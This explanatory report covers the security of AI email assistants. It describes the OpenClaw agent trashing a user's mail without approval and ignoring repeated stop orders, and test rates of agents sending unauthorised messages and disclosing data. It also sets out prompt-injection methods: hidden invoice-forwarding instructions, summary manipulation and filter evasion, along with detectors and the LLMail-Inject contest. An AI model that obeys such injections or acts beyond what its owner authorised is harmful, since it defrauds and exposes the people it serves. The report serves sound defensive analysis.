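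Lockdown Mode is much stricter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode became available to large organisations, schools and healthcare providers on 13 February 2026, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. Lockdown Mode limits or turns off live web access, images in answers, file downloads, Deep Research, Agent Mode and live connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only from copies OpenAI has stored, so no request reaches an attacker's server. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold regardless of what the model has read.

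Lockdown Mode would have stopped ShadowLeak, which needed both Deep Research and live web access. With Agent Mode off, ChatGPT could not have sent the resignation letter either. But a personal user who turns off live connectors and Agent Mode loses most of ChatGPT's functions as an email assistant. Organisations have a better option because administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within each app, stay available in Lockdown Mode. If the mail app lists searching and sending as separate actions, a company could allow searching and block sending.

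Willison (2026) approved of the design because it does not rely on an AI system to judge what is safe. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker trying to steal data. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users. Both could be right, since few people are worth weeks of a skilled attacker's time. Automated attacks may weaken that argument, although few criminals today could match the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-Red, which was as much as it used for some of its largest post-training runs.

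OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features whose network access creates risks the industry hasn't fully dealt with. It plans to remove each label once it judges the protection good enough for general use.

### What ChatGPT can do with a mailbox in late 2026

OpenAI has meanwhile given its agents more freedom. In September 2026 it introduced dots, agents that run all the time, each with its own cloud computer and browser. A dot can use connected tools, handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message or Slack.

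OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model behind dots, describes a policy on when the model must stop and get the user's approval. For example, it must do so before sending "certain communications", which implies that it may send others without asking. A ChatGPT user can therefore have an agent that reads their mail, drafts replies and sends some of them without approval. The card doesn't list the Gmail permissions involved or specify which messages need approval.

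The model receives this policy as instructions, so the policy only works if the model follows it. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions designed to provoke mistakes. Astra sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 1.7 per cent of the relevant tests without the policy and 1.4 per cent with it. The policy made no clear difference to improper data disclosure, which occurred at a rate of 4.3 per cent without it and 4.5 per cent with it. Both rates with the policy were much lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were 8.4 and 8.8 per cent respectively under the same policy.

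A second model, Auto-review, checks some of a dot's actions and can block them. OpenAI found Auto-review somewhat less reliable when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. That will come up often in email, because a user who asks a dot to answer urgent messages hasn't said what each reply may contain.

### How well the newer models resist injections

Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the attacks in OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23 per cent. Failures fell from about one in 27 attacks to about one in 480.

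Most people who use ChatGPT have a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers Sol, the version for paying users, and Luna, the version for free users. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the journalist 鲍 reports that Sol scored 97.13 per cent for resisting indirect injection and Luna 95.80 per cent. If the test was the same as Astra's, Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra, and Luna about 20 times. Both models are already a generation old, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

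Astra did worse in an outside test by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems against attacks. Gray Swan tried 1,810 injections from contests it had held earlier in 2026. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5 per cent of cases, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the failure rate in OpenAI's internal test, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3 per cent of the time. The figure for repeated attempts is more useful for email, because a stranger can send 15 messages as easily as one. The 8.5 per cent estimate may be too low for an attacker who adapts to Astra, because the injections came from contests held months before its release.

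In its most relevant test, OpenAI ran dots on simulated inboxes of 500 emails each, 166 of them written by a version of GPT-Red. GPT-Red had information about the confirmation policy and the agent's tools, and its emails were designed to make dots disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded over 100 runs. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised an email based on what the agent did. None of its 2,638 attempts, made in 100 separate series, succeeded.

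These results are impressive because the attacker was well informed and could adapt. But attempts within a series build on one another, so the results are less conclusive than the number of emails suggests. If each series counts as one attacker, zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent. OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model had already learned to resist this kind of attacker.

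Human testers often posed as coworkers or online services. Dots resisted their malicious attachments and hidden instructions, and every attempt to move data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address failed. But the testers found problems with how dots handled sensitive information and when dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which mitigated the problems in the scenarios it retested. It released dots while still working on some known vulnerabilities. OpenAI judged this acceptable because the remaining attacks typically took a lot of preparation, worked only with very permissive user requests or advanced techniques across several services, and were often difficult to reproduce.

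## The October 2026 invoice fraud campaign: attackers begin writing to the assistant

Researchers staged the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT, but on 22 October 2026 the email-security firm Sublime Security saw criminals try something similar. They sent companies fake invoices, an old fraud, but each email also contained an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any AI agent that processed the mailbox. Sublime published its findings four days later as *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*.

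*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the visible part of the email. Most recipients were financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The email appeared to come from their own chief executive or a co-founder, and it included an invoice for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. A 10 per cent discount was about to expire, and a fake chain of replies made it look as if the purchase was already under discussion.

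Microsoft (2026) had already described the same tactics in a campaign of more than a million emails, in which a fake chief executive asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 and forwarded an invented exchange with the software company ServiceNow. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Microsoft found those emails in early August and that about 88 per cent of the targets were American. The October emails added the hidden instruction for the agent to forward the message and its PDF to an accounts-payable address at the recipient's company.

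### Why the attacker asked for so little

The injection told the agent to forward an invoice to accounts payable, not to pay anyone, change bank details or reveal data. Financial controllers forward invoices this way all the time, so a model that checked whether the action suited its user's work would find little wrong with it, and a controller asked to confirm it might approve it.

The forwarded copy would also be more convincing than the original because it would come from the controller's real account. The original came from a stranger using the chief executive's name, and Sublime's software treats a first-time sender as a warning sign. An accounts payable clerk would see an invoice that the chief executive had apparently sent to the controller and the controller had forwarded for payment. Trent adds that the forwarded email might trigger an automated intake process.

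Some of the limits developers place on assistants would not have helped. A rule against sending mail outside the company would have permitted this message, and blocking images and links would have made no difference because the attacker wasn't trying to get data out. But the Considus server's rule about addresses found only in a message's body would have blocked the forward, unless the owner had approved the address or it had also appeared elsewhere in the mailbox.

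For the injection to succeed, the company needed an agent with permission to forward mail, the agent had to follow the injected instructions, the address had to exist, and someone in accounts payable had to believe the invoice was real. Trent thinks the attacker had researched the targets, but an email to a wrongly guessed address would just bounce. If the injection failed, the controller might still fall for the visible email.

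The hidden instructions also made the emails easier to detect than plain fake invoices would have been. Such instructions are suspicious in themselves, and they were among the signals that Sublime's software used to catch the campaign. Adding them only makes sense for a criminal if enough agents obey to make up for the extra emails that filters catch.

### What several models did with the email

Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some flagged the injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent doesn't name the models or say how many fell into each group. Trent also doesn't mention any model forwarding the email, so the test is better evidence of how models describe such a message than of what an agent with a forwarding tool would do.

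If a summary omits the hidden text, the software around the model may have removed the text before the model received it, or the model may have read it and ignored it. An agent could also leave the instruction out of its summary and still follow it. A user who reads only the summary can't tell which of these happened. A summary that repeats the instruction at least gives the user a chance to notice it, but a busy controller who reads that an invoice should go to accounts payable may take this as sensible advice.

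The mixed results also mean that a mailbox's safety depends partly on which model the assistant's developer chose. Attackers don't need to know which model a company uses, because they can send the same email to every company.

### Emails that try to change the summary

On 7 October, 19 days before Sublime's report, another email-security firm, Barracuda, described a campaign that also targeted both the person and the assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the email carried a password-protected attachment that would steal login details or install malware. Hidden text in the email could make an assistant present it as legitimate or urgent, drawing the attention of a recipient who had overlooked it. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's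 payment details as a false priority item in its summary.

These attacks can work even on an assistant that can only read email. In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, an article for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) explains that the attacker wants the fraudulent request to reach the employee as the assistant's own recommendation. He quotes the developer Apollo Raines, who says that people distrust suspicious emails but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". Arntz considers an assistant that can also act a more serious problem, since it might carry out the request itself or disclose private information. His article relies on Barracuda's research, so it doesn't independently confirm the attacks.

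Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails in July 2025. The campaign Sublime reported went further than Barracuda's October examples because it tried to make the agent use the mailbox, not just mislead its owner.

### Most injections are aimed at spam filters

Earlier in 2026, Sublime's staff had played down attacks on email assistants. In May, Bertiger and Wescott wrote that injections against agents that manage a mailbox were mostly proofs of concept, and that few would appear in the wild until such agents became the norm. On 25 June, Scholten and Filar reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026) that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing were meant to make AI security tools classify malicious mail as harmless.

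An injection that gets past a spam filter delivers an ordinary phishing email, and the criminal still has to deceive the reader. Other companies have found such attempts too. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, with hidden text telling a language model to classify it as benign. According to TechInformed, the security firm Proofpoint found a phishing email with instructions meant to keep an AI detector reasoning for so long that the message might get through.

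Many of Sublime's cases contain no instructions. One phishing email that Bertiger and Wescott examined included hidden text from a real Adidas newsletter, and another included a passage from a romance novel. The attackers hoped that this harmless material would make a filter misjudge the message. Sublime calls this "indirect prompt injection", but that term usually refers to text containing instructions for a model to follow.

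*Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that Barracuda found the same trick, which it calls "text salting", in more than a million phishing emails. Depending on which firm's terminology is used, those emails are either a huge wave of prompt injection or a new round of spam evasion. Either way, they are poor evidence of attacks on email assistants, because the senders were trying to get past a filter.

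It's also hard to know how often the trick works. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", although he could imagine a situation where it would. He had seen a few dozen unique cases in the week of the interview. But a security firm mostly studies the emails its product flags, and an email that fooled the product is much less likely to be in its sample.

### How often criminals target email assistants

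No public figure shows how many emails carry instructions for assistants or how many assistants follow them. Bertiger and Wescott put the kind of injections that make headlines at less than 1 per cent, probably of the injections Sublime sees, though they don't make this clear. Their figure predates the October campaign by about five months.

A simple count of suspicious emails can badly overstate the number of injection attempts. Microsoft (2026) searched for emails with hidden instructions for AI systems, and after some adjustments most of the matches were harmless, including messages from security products and from researchers running tests. On 9 February 2026, the daily number of matches jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million, and it later reached 2.37 million. Microsoft's researchers examined a sample of the messages and found no instructions for assistants. The senders were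 using hidden content to get offers of business loans past spam filters.

Addison (2026), in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, reports that the security company Darktrace has seen a 90 per cent rise in the number of customer deployments with signs of possible injection attempts since it began monitoring for them in late 2025. Addison gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 10 deployments to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Darktrace scores how densely prompt-like wording occurs in an email, which should produce fewer false alarms than looking for isolated matches, but Addison acknowledges that the company can't always be certain what a suspicious email was for. A researcher quoted in TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* was similarly unsure about a single message, whose wording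 strongly suggested an injection but could have been meaningless filler or a deliberate false trail.

Expert Insights' *AI-Era Threats Spread Beyond Email Into SaaS, Collaboration Apps, and AI Assistants* (2026) covers a Proofpoint survey of 1,453 security professionals, 42 per cent of whom said their organisation had experienced an "AI-related incident". Two-thirds of that group had seen threats in email. "AI-related incident" is too broad a category to determine from it how many of them had received an injected email.

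Injection attempts on the public web have been counted better. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers searched saved copies of web pages for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. They found many harmless pranks and warned that their method might miss unusual wording. According to a summary on daily.dev, malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though most of what Google found was unsophisticated.

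Outsiders can repeat a search of public web pages, but they can't search private mailboxes. The public has to rely on mail providers and security firms for evidence of email attacks, and many of these companies sell protection against the attacks they report.

### Documented attempts, but no known losses

Nobody has publicly identified a company whose agent obeyed the October instruction. Addison wrote in May that prompt injection of any kind had only a handful of confirmed victims. The simplest explanation is that few of these emails reach an agent that has permission to forward mail and would follow a stranger's instruction.

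Successful attacks could also go unnoticed. If a company paid one of the October invoices, its records would show an email forwarded to accounts payable from the controller's account. Unless someone checked the agent's activity, the company would probably blame the controller and record an ordinary case of invoice fraud. It would also have little reason to publicise the loss. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that this attack failed than it would be for attacks people readily notice, such as an assistant sending strange messages to customers.

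Sublime had a commercial reason to publicise its discovery. On 21 October, the day before it observed the campaign, it published a post titled *Stop email prompt injection to safely enable AI agents in the inbox*. A firm that starts looking for something is more likely to find it, so the timing doesn't make the discovery doubtful. Sublime had also been willing to call such attacks rare in May and June, which makes its October report more credible.

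Predictions that the technique will spread have weaker support. Trent compares it with QR codes and calendar invitations, which other criminals adopted once they had proved profitable, but nobody has yet shown that injections aimed at email assistants are profitable. Trent calls the technique experimental and expects its growth to depend on how many organisations let agents act on mail. That expectation fits Bertiger and Wescott's earlier forecast, and criminals are unlikely to ignore such agents once many finance departments use them.

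Companies can protect themselves against the October fraud without waiting for models to improve. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, and Trent recommends calling back to verify a request. These checks work whether the controller or an agent forwarded the invoice. Developers can also remove hidden text before the model reads an email, which would have stopped this injection. But genuine suppliers also ask customers, in visible text, to pass invoices to accounts payable, so an assistant can't treat every such request as an attack. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a page advertising its protection, acknowledges that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection completely.

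Payments are unusual because a second person checks them. Most things an email assistant might do, such as answering a customer or sending a colleague a file, take effect as soon as the message goes out.

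## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: harm with no attacker

In February 2026, an AI agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had told the agent to wait for her approval, but it did not. Nobody had attacked her or planted an instruction in her mail.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is designed to take the initiative and is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, including their inbox.

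### What Yue reported

Yue had used OpenClaw successfully for weeks on what she called a toy inbox before she gave it her real one. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to search Gmail and clear out old messages. One command included a note of the plan to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed the processes.

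Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This reply seems to contradict her explanation, but it is poor evidence of what was in the model's context while it was deleting mail. Her question repeated the instruction, and a language model will readily produce a confession when a user reproaches it.

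Yue's explanation is plausible, and researchers have since reproduced the failure she described. But CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that there are no public session logs or developer post-mortem to confirm it. A leftover instruction may also have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue told another user that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one.

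### How much she lost

Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 emails. In a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent put the number in the "hundreds", but that total included mail it had only archived. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* treats the episode as a near miss. Public databases of AI incidents also disagree. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* records hundreds of deletions.

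A partial loss is the most credible version, because the agent's plan spared recent mail and Yue interrupted it.

Yue could probably have recovered most of the mail OpenClaw removed from her inbox. Archived messages stay in the mailbox, and the plan in the screenshot was to move mail to the trash rather than erase it. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* explains that a deleted Gmail message stays in the trash for 30 days and that the user can restore it during that time. None of the reports mentions whether Yue restored any messages.

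Another OpenClaw user's mistake was harder to undo. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that software engineer Chris Boyd connected the agent to his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to random contacts.

### How a summary can remove an instruction

A model's context has a maximum size, called the context window, and fills up as the software adds every email, command and result. When it is nearly full, the software pauses the agent, has a language model summarise the transcript, and then discards all or most of the transcript. The agent continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agent software does this when the window is about 90 to 95 per cent full.

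The summary is supposed to preserve the goal, the progress so far and the next steps so that the agent can carry on. An instruction to wait for approval is none of these. A summary could accurately record that the user wants old mail cleared out and that the agent has found 200 candidates, yet leave out the condition that made the task safe. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that errors in the summary can't be detected from the compacted text alone, so the agent would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The agent can reread the emails but not Yue's instruction, which existed only in the conversation.

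A small inbox doesn't fill enough of the context to trigger compaction. Suppose an average email takes up 500 tokens and the software compacts the conversation at 100,000. A test inbox of 40 emails would use a fifth of that, so the owner's instruction would stay in the context word for word. With a real inbox, the agent would reach the limit after about 200 emails. If Yue's explanation is right, her weeks of testing never triggered compaction, so more weeks on the same inbox wouldn't have revealed the problem.

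### Reproducing the failure

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on Yue's case. The researchers gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

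The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted mail without approval in 30. The instruction survived in only 25 summaries. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing, or 37 per cent, compared with two of the 25 where it remained. These rates are rough, because the 100 sessions came from 20 random starting points and five versions of the message to continue.

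The researchers then repeated the instruction immediately after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, which is still a lot for an agent that has just received the rule again. In one session described in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When that happens, repeating the rule leaves the agent with conflicting instructions.

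Compaction is also more likely to drop the instruction when the inbox is large. In one of the team's wider tests, on records of agents using tools, the summaries kept about 90 per cent of users' instructions in 10,000-token conversations. The share fell steadily as conversations grew to 100,000 tokens.

The inbox experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, so its rates may not apply to newer assistants. But other models have the same problem. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on tasks with a rule such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in context, but after compaction they broke it in 30 per cent of cases overall, ranging from zero for one model to 59 per cent for two others. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and longer ones would have produced lower rates.

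The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. One model that had seemed immune broke the rules in 53 per cent of cases when it worked from another model's summary. Compaction also weakened company-specific rules far more than rules against obviously harmful acts, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, which models tend to refuse anyway. Yue's instruction was vulnerable because deleting old mail is normal for an email assistant.

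Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6 per cent of users' requirements for what to build, but about 37 per cent of their instructions on what not to do or touch. In a separate test, the summarising model dropped about one of three rules at the first compaction and two by the tenth, even though it was told to keep constraints. Each summary was based on the previous one, so a lost rule never came back. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, so better models may reduce the problem.

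### Rules in the conversation and limits in software

Developers can protect an instruction by keeping it where compaction doesn't touch it. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, where developers put their standing instructions, but raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90 per cent of users' constraints by having a small model pick them out as they came in and add them to each summary.

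OpenClaw has a memory file that serves a similar purpose. After the deletion, the agent recorded Yue's rule there, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this file effectively survives compaction. Storing the rule there from the start would have been much better. However, the agent can edit the file, and the rule is still only text that the model may not follow. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted mail even with the instruction in its context.

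Yue wanted suggestions first, and the agent needed only read access to make them. With Gmail's read-only scope, it couldn't have deleted anything even if it had lost her instruction completely, because Google would have rejected the request. After seeing the list of suggestions, she could have deleted the messages herself or granted a broader permission. This is less convenient than approving the list in a chat, but the extra work is small for a one-off clear-out.

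The limit has to apply to the account, not just to the agent's tools. OpenClaw was running commands on Yue's computer, so withholding a delete tool would have achieved little if it could delete email with a command. Leaving out tools, as the Considus server does, works when the agent has no other way to access the mailbox.

An assistant that regularly tidies the inbox needs the permission to do its job, so a confirmation enforced by software suits it better. The model can request a deletion, but the program that carries it out waits until the owner has approved that specific list of emails. Compaction can't remove this step because the step isn't part of the conversation. It can be built into the agent's own software or imposed by the mail provider, as in Google's rules for AI agents in Gmail. Owners may still approve a bad list without reading it, but Yue would at least have been shown one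 before anything was deleted.

### Stop controls and what OpenClaw changed

OpenClaw already had a stop command that didn't rely on the model's judgement. Commenters told Yue that the software would recognise a message containing only "stop", but she had used other words each time, as most people would in a panic.

Within days of the incident, the developers widened the list. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", along with stop words in several other languages, and allowed punctuation after the phrase (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but two of the new phrases match messages in her screenshot. Her remaining order, "Stop don't do anything", isn't among the notes' examples, and the software still requires the phrase to be the whole message.

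Strict matching keeps a message like "stop sending me the weather" from halting everything. But it leaves the owner guessing which words work while the agent is deleting mail. A stop button on the phone would remove the guesswork. A limit on how many messages the agent can trash before it must pause would help even an owner who wasn't watching.

OpenClaw's August 2026 release notes list fixes for silent context loss during resets and memory searches, and for preserving the conversation when a memory-saving step fails. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released in September, included changes to memory and security. These fixes address related faults but don't guarantee that an instruction given in chat will survive every summary.

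### Whether it was user error

When someone on X asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she said it was a rookie mistake. She said she had become overconfident after the agent worked well on the toy inbox for weeks. Several commenters agreed, and Tom's Hardware said the agent was "borderline guaranteed" to eventually forget a rule given in the main chat. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had also warned that the tool was unfinished.

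This explains why an experimental agent had permission to delete her real mail and why the only safeguard was an instruction in a chat, both of which she could have avoided.

It doesn't explain why the software could discard a safety instruction without telling her, or why it ignored several clear orders to stop. Yue had also been more careful than many users would be. She tried the agent on a small inbox first, removed instructions that might make it act too readily, and told it to wait. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that the first sentence on OpenClaw's website advertised that it "clears your inbox". A user who believes that claim shouldn't need to know how compaction works to keep their mail.

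Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who asked how anyone could delegate to such systems with confidence if Meta's own safety director had trouble. Crawford also criticised "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. Blaming the user can have the same effect if it leaves the developer with nothing to fix. OpenClaw's developers evidently found something to fix, because they changed the stop command.

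### Copilot and the confidential emails

Around the same time, in early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential, despite data loss prevention policies meant to keep Copilot away from them. User error played no part in this failure.

The problem was first spotted on 21 January, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, and Microsoft tracked it as CW1226324. It affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected. However, a sent reply often contains the message it answers. BBC News' *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* reports that a notice on a support site for NHS workers in England attributed the fault to a "code issue".

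Microsoft began releasing a fix in February and later said it had deployed a configuration update to customers worldwide. In a statement quoted in UNB's *Copilot error*, the company said Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails the user had written. It said access controls and data protection policies had remained in place, but that this was not how Copilot was meant to behave. This seems to mean nobody could use Copilot to read mail they weren't already allowed to open. If so, the bug was much less serious than one like EchoLeak, which could leak data to outsiders. But the policies were meant to keep this mail away from the AI even when its author was asking, and they failed to for weeks. When Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* covered the bug, Microsoft had not said how many customers were affected.

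The companies had put their rule in software, where no summary could erase it, but it failed because the software had a bug. Developers therefore need to test limits in code like any other feature. Copilot had access to the folders and relied on a further check to exclude the labelled messages, so when the check failed, it could read them. Denying Copilot permission to read those folders would have been a less fragile limit, because a faulty label check would then have exposed nothing, but Copilot also couldn't have helped anyone find an email they had sent.

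## The LLMail-Inject contest: how well defences hold on a test assistant

Many people have to attack the same assistant under known conditions to estimate how often a safeguard fails, because a single incident shows only that it can. Microsoft held a public contest of this kind, LLMail-Inject, in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the results, reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts using 208,095 distinct prompts.

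### The test assistant

Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes the target as a simulated email client. A user asks the client for something, such as a summary of the latest emails about a project. The client searches a mailbox for relevant messages and passes them to a language model, which can also send email. The contestant plays an outsider who has emailed the user, and wins a level by getting the model to make a particular tool call that the user did not request.

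Microsoft built four scenarios, which differed in how many emails the model read at once, where the contestant's email came among them, and whether the contestant also had to steal information from the inbox. In some, the software did not retrieve the contestant's email by default, so the contestant first had to write an email that the search would return. The attacker in EchoLeak had to do the same.

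Each scenario was run with two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, and five defence settings, for a total of 40 levels. Contestants knew which defence they were facing and could automate their submissions within rate limits.

Contestants could not read the assistant's replies. The winner, who competed alone as 0xSombra, regretted this and told Microsoft that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first" (*Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). Radware's researchers could read ChatGPT's displayed reasoning, which they used to refine ShadowLeak.

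The first phase drew 621 participants in 224 teams, who made 370,724 of the attempts. Microsoft planned to end the contest on 20 January 2025 but reserved the right to extend it if fewer than four teams had solved at least a tenth of the levels. The contest ran into February, so some levels were probably hard.

The second phase began on 13 March with two of the old scenarios and stronger defences. Microsoft upgraded its detectors, rewrote the standing instructions and the user's question to discourage the model from obeying emails, and added a blocklist of attacks that had worked before and their paraphrases.

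### How the five defences work

Spotlighting changes how untrusted text looks to the model. The software can put a random marker before and after an email, insert a special character between its words, or convert the whole email into an encoding that the model can still read. The standing instructions tell the model never to obey text presented this way. The model may still obey it, and Microsoft acknowledges that each version trades off protection, ease of use and how well the model does its task.

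Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. It checks the text before the model acts on it, and the developer decides what happens to flagged emails. A classifier like this is easy to add because the assistant doesn't have to change. But it learns from past attacks, so an attacker can try to get past it with wording unlike anything in its training data.

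The third setting used a language model as a judge. The developer asks a general-purpose model, rather than a specially trained classifier, whether a text contains an attack. The judge can draw on a much broader understanding of language, but it has to read the attacker's email, so the attacker can try to mislead it too.

TaskTracker examines a language model's activations, the large sets of numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than the wording of the text. It records them once after the user's request and again after the model has read the emails. A simple classifier then checks the difference for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task to another one. The developer must be able to inspect the model's internals, which rules out most models rented from another company.

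In the last setting, Microsoft ran all of these together, and a single email had to get past every one.

All five defences are probabilistic, and none restricts what the model can do once an attack succeeds. The assistant had a tool for sending email at every level, so the contest did not test assistants that lack such a tool or need the owner's approval to use it.

### What the detectors caught

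A detector's recall is the share of attacks that it flags. In the first phase, text classifiers, the type of detector that includes Prompt Shields, had a recall of 60 to 68 per cent, while the model judge reached 99.4 per cent. Out of every 1,000 attacks, the classifiers missed 320 to 400 and the judge missed six.

In the second phase, recall fell to between 43 and 49 per cent for the classifiers and to 96.5 per cent for the judge, which missed 35 attacks in 1,000, almost six times as many as in the first phase. Recall probably fell because the attacks had changed, rather than because the detectors had become worse. Contestants had had months to study the detectors, and the blocklist pushed them to invent attacks that looked different from the old ones.

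The judge's recall is an average over hundreds of people, many of them beginners, so a high figure doesn't mean the judge is good enough to build a product on. Strong attackers did much better than average. One person, 0xSombra, solved 36 of the 40 levels. Each defence guarded eight levels, so with only four unsolved, 0xSombra must have beaten every defence, including the full combination, on at least half of its levels.

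Stacking the defences also increases false alarms, because each detector raises some and an email counts as suspicious if any one of them flags it. In the researchers' test, the combined defences flagged about 10 per cent of genuine emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse.

At that rate, someone who receives 50 emails a day would have five wrongly flagged. An assistant that left those out of its summary could easily miss something urgent. The alarms would also be of little use as warnings. If ten emails in 10,000 were malicious and the combined defences caught all ten, they would also flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Enron's mail is more than 20 years old, and the rate on modern mail, with its newsletters and automated notices, could be higher or lower.

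Figures like these don't transfer well between settings. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 injection detectors, not including Prompt Shields, on three public benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks simulate agents that use tools, and the third, BIPIA, includes questions about emails. Liu adjusted each detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless text, so that their recall could be compared.

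A detector called PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1 per cent of those in AgentDojo, one of the agent benchmarks. Liu found that its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. At its normal setting, PIGuard also flagged 29.5 per cent of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, including a confirmation that a password had been updated. An agent usually needs several tool results to finish a task, so these false alarms would have interrupted about 60 per cent of its tasks.

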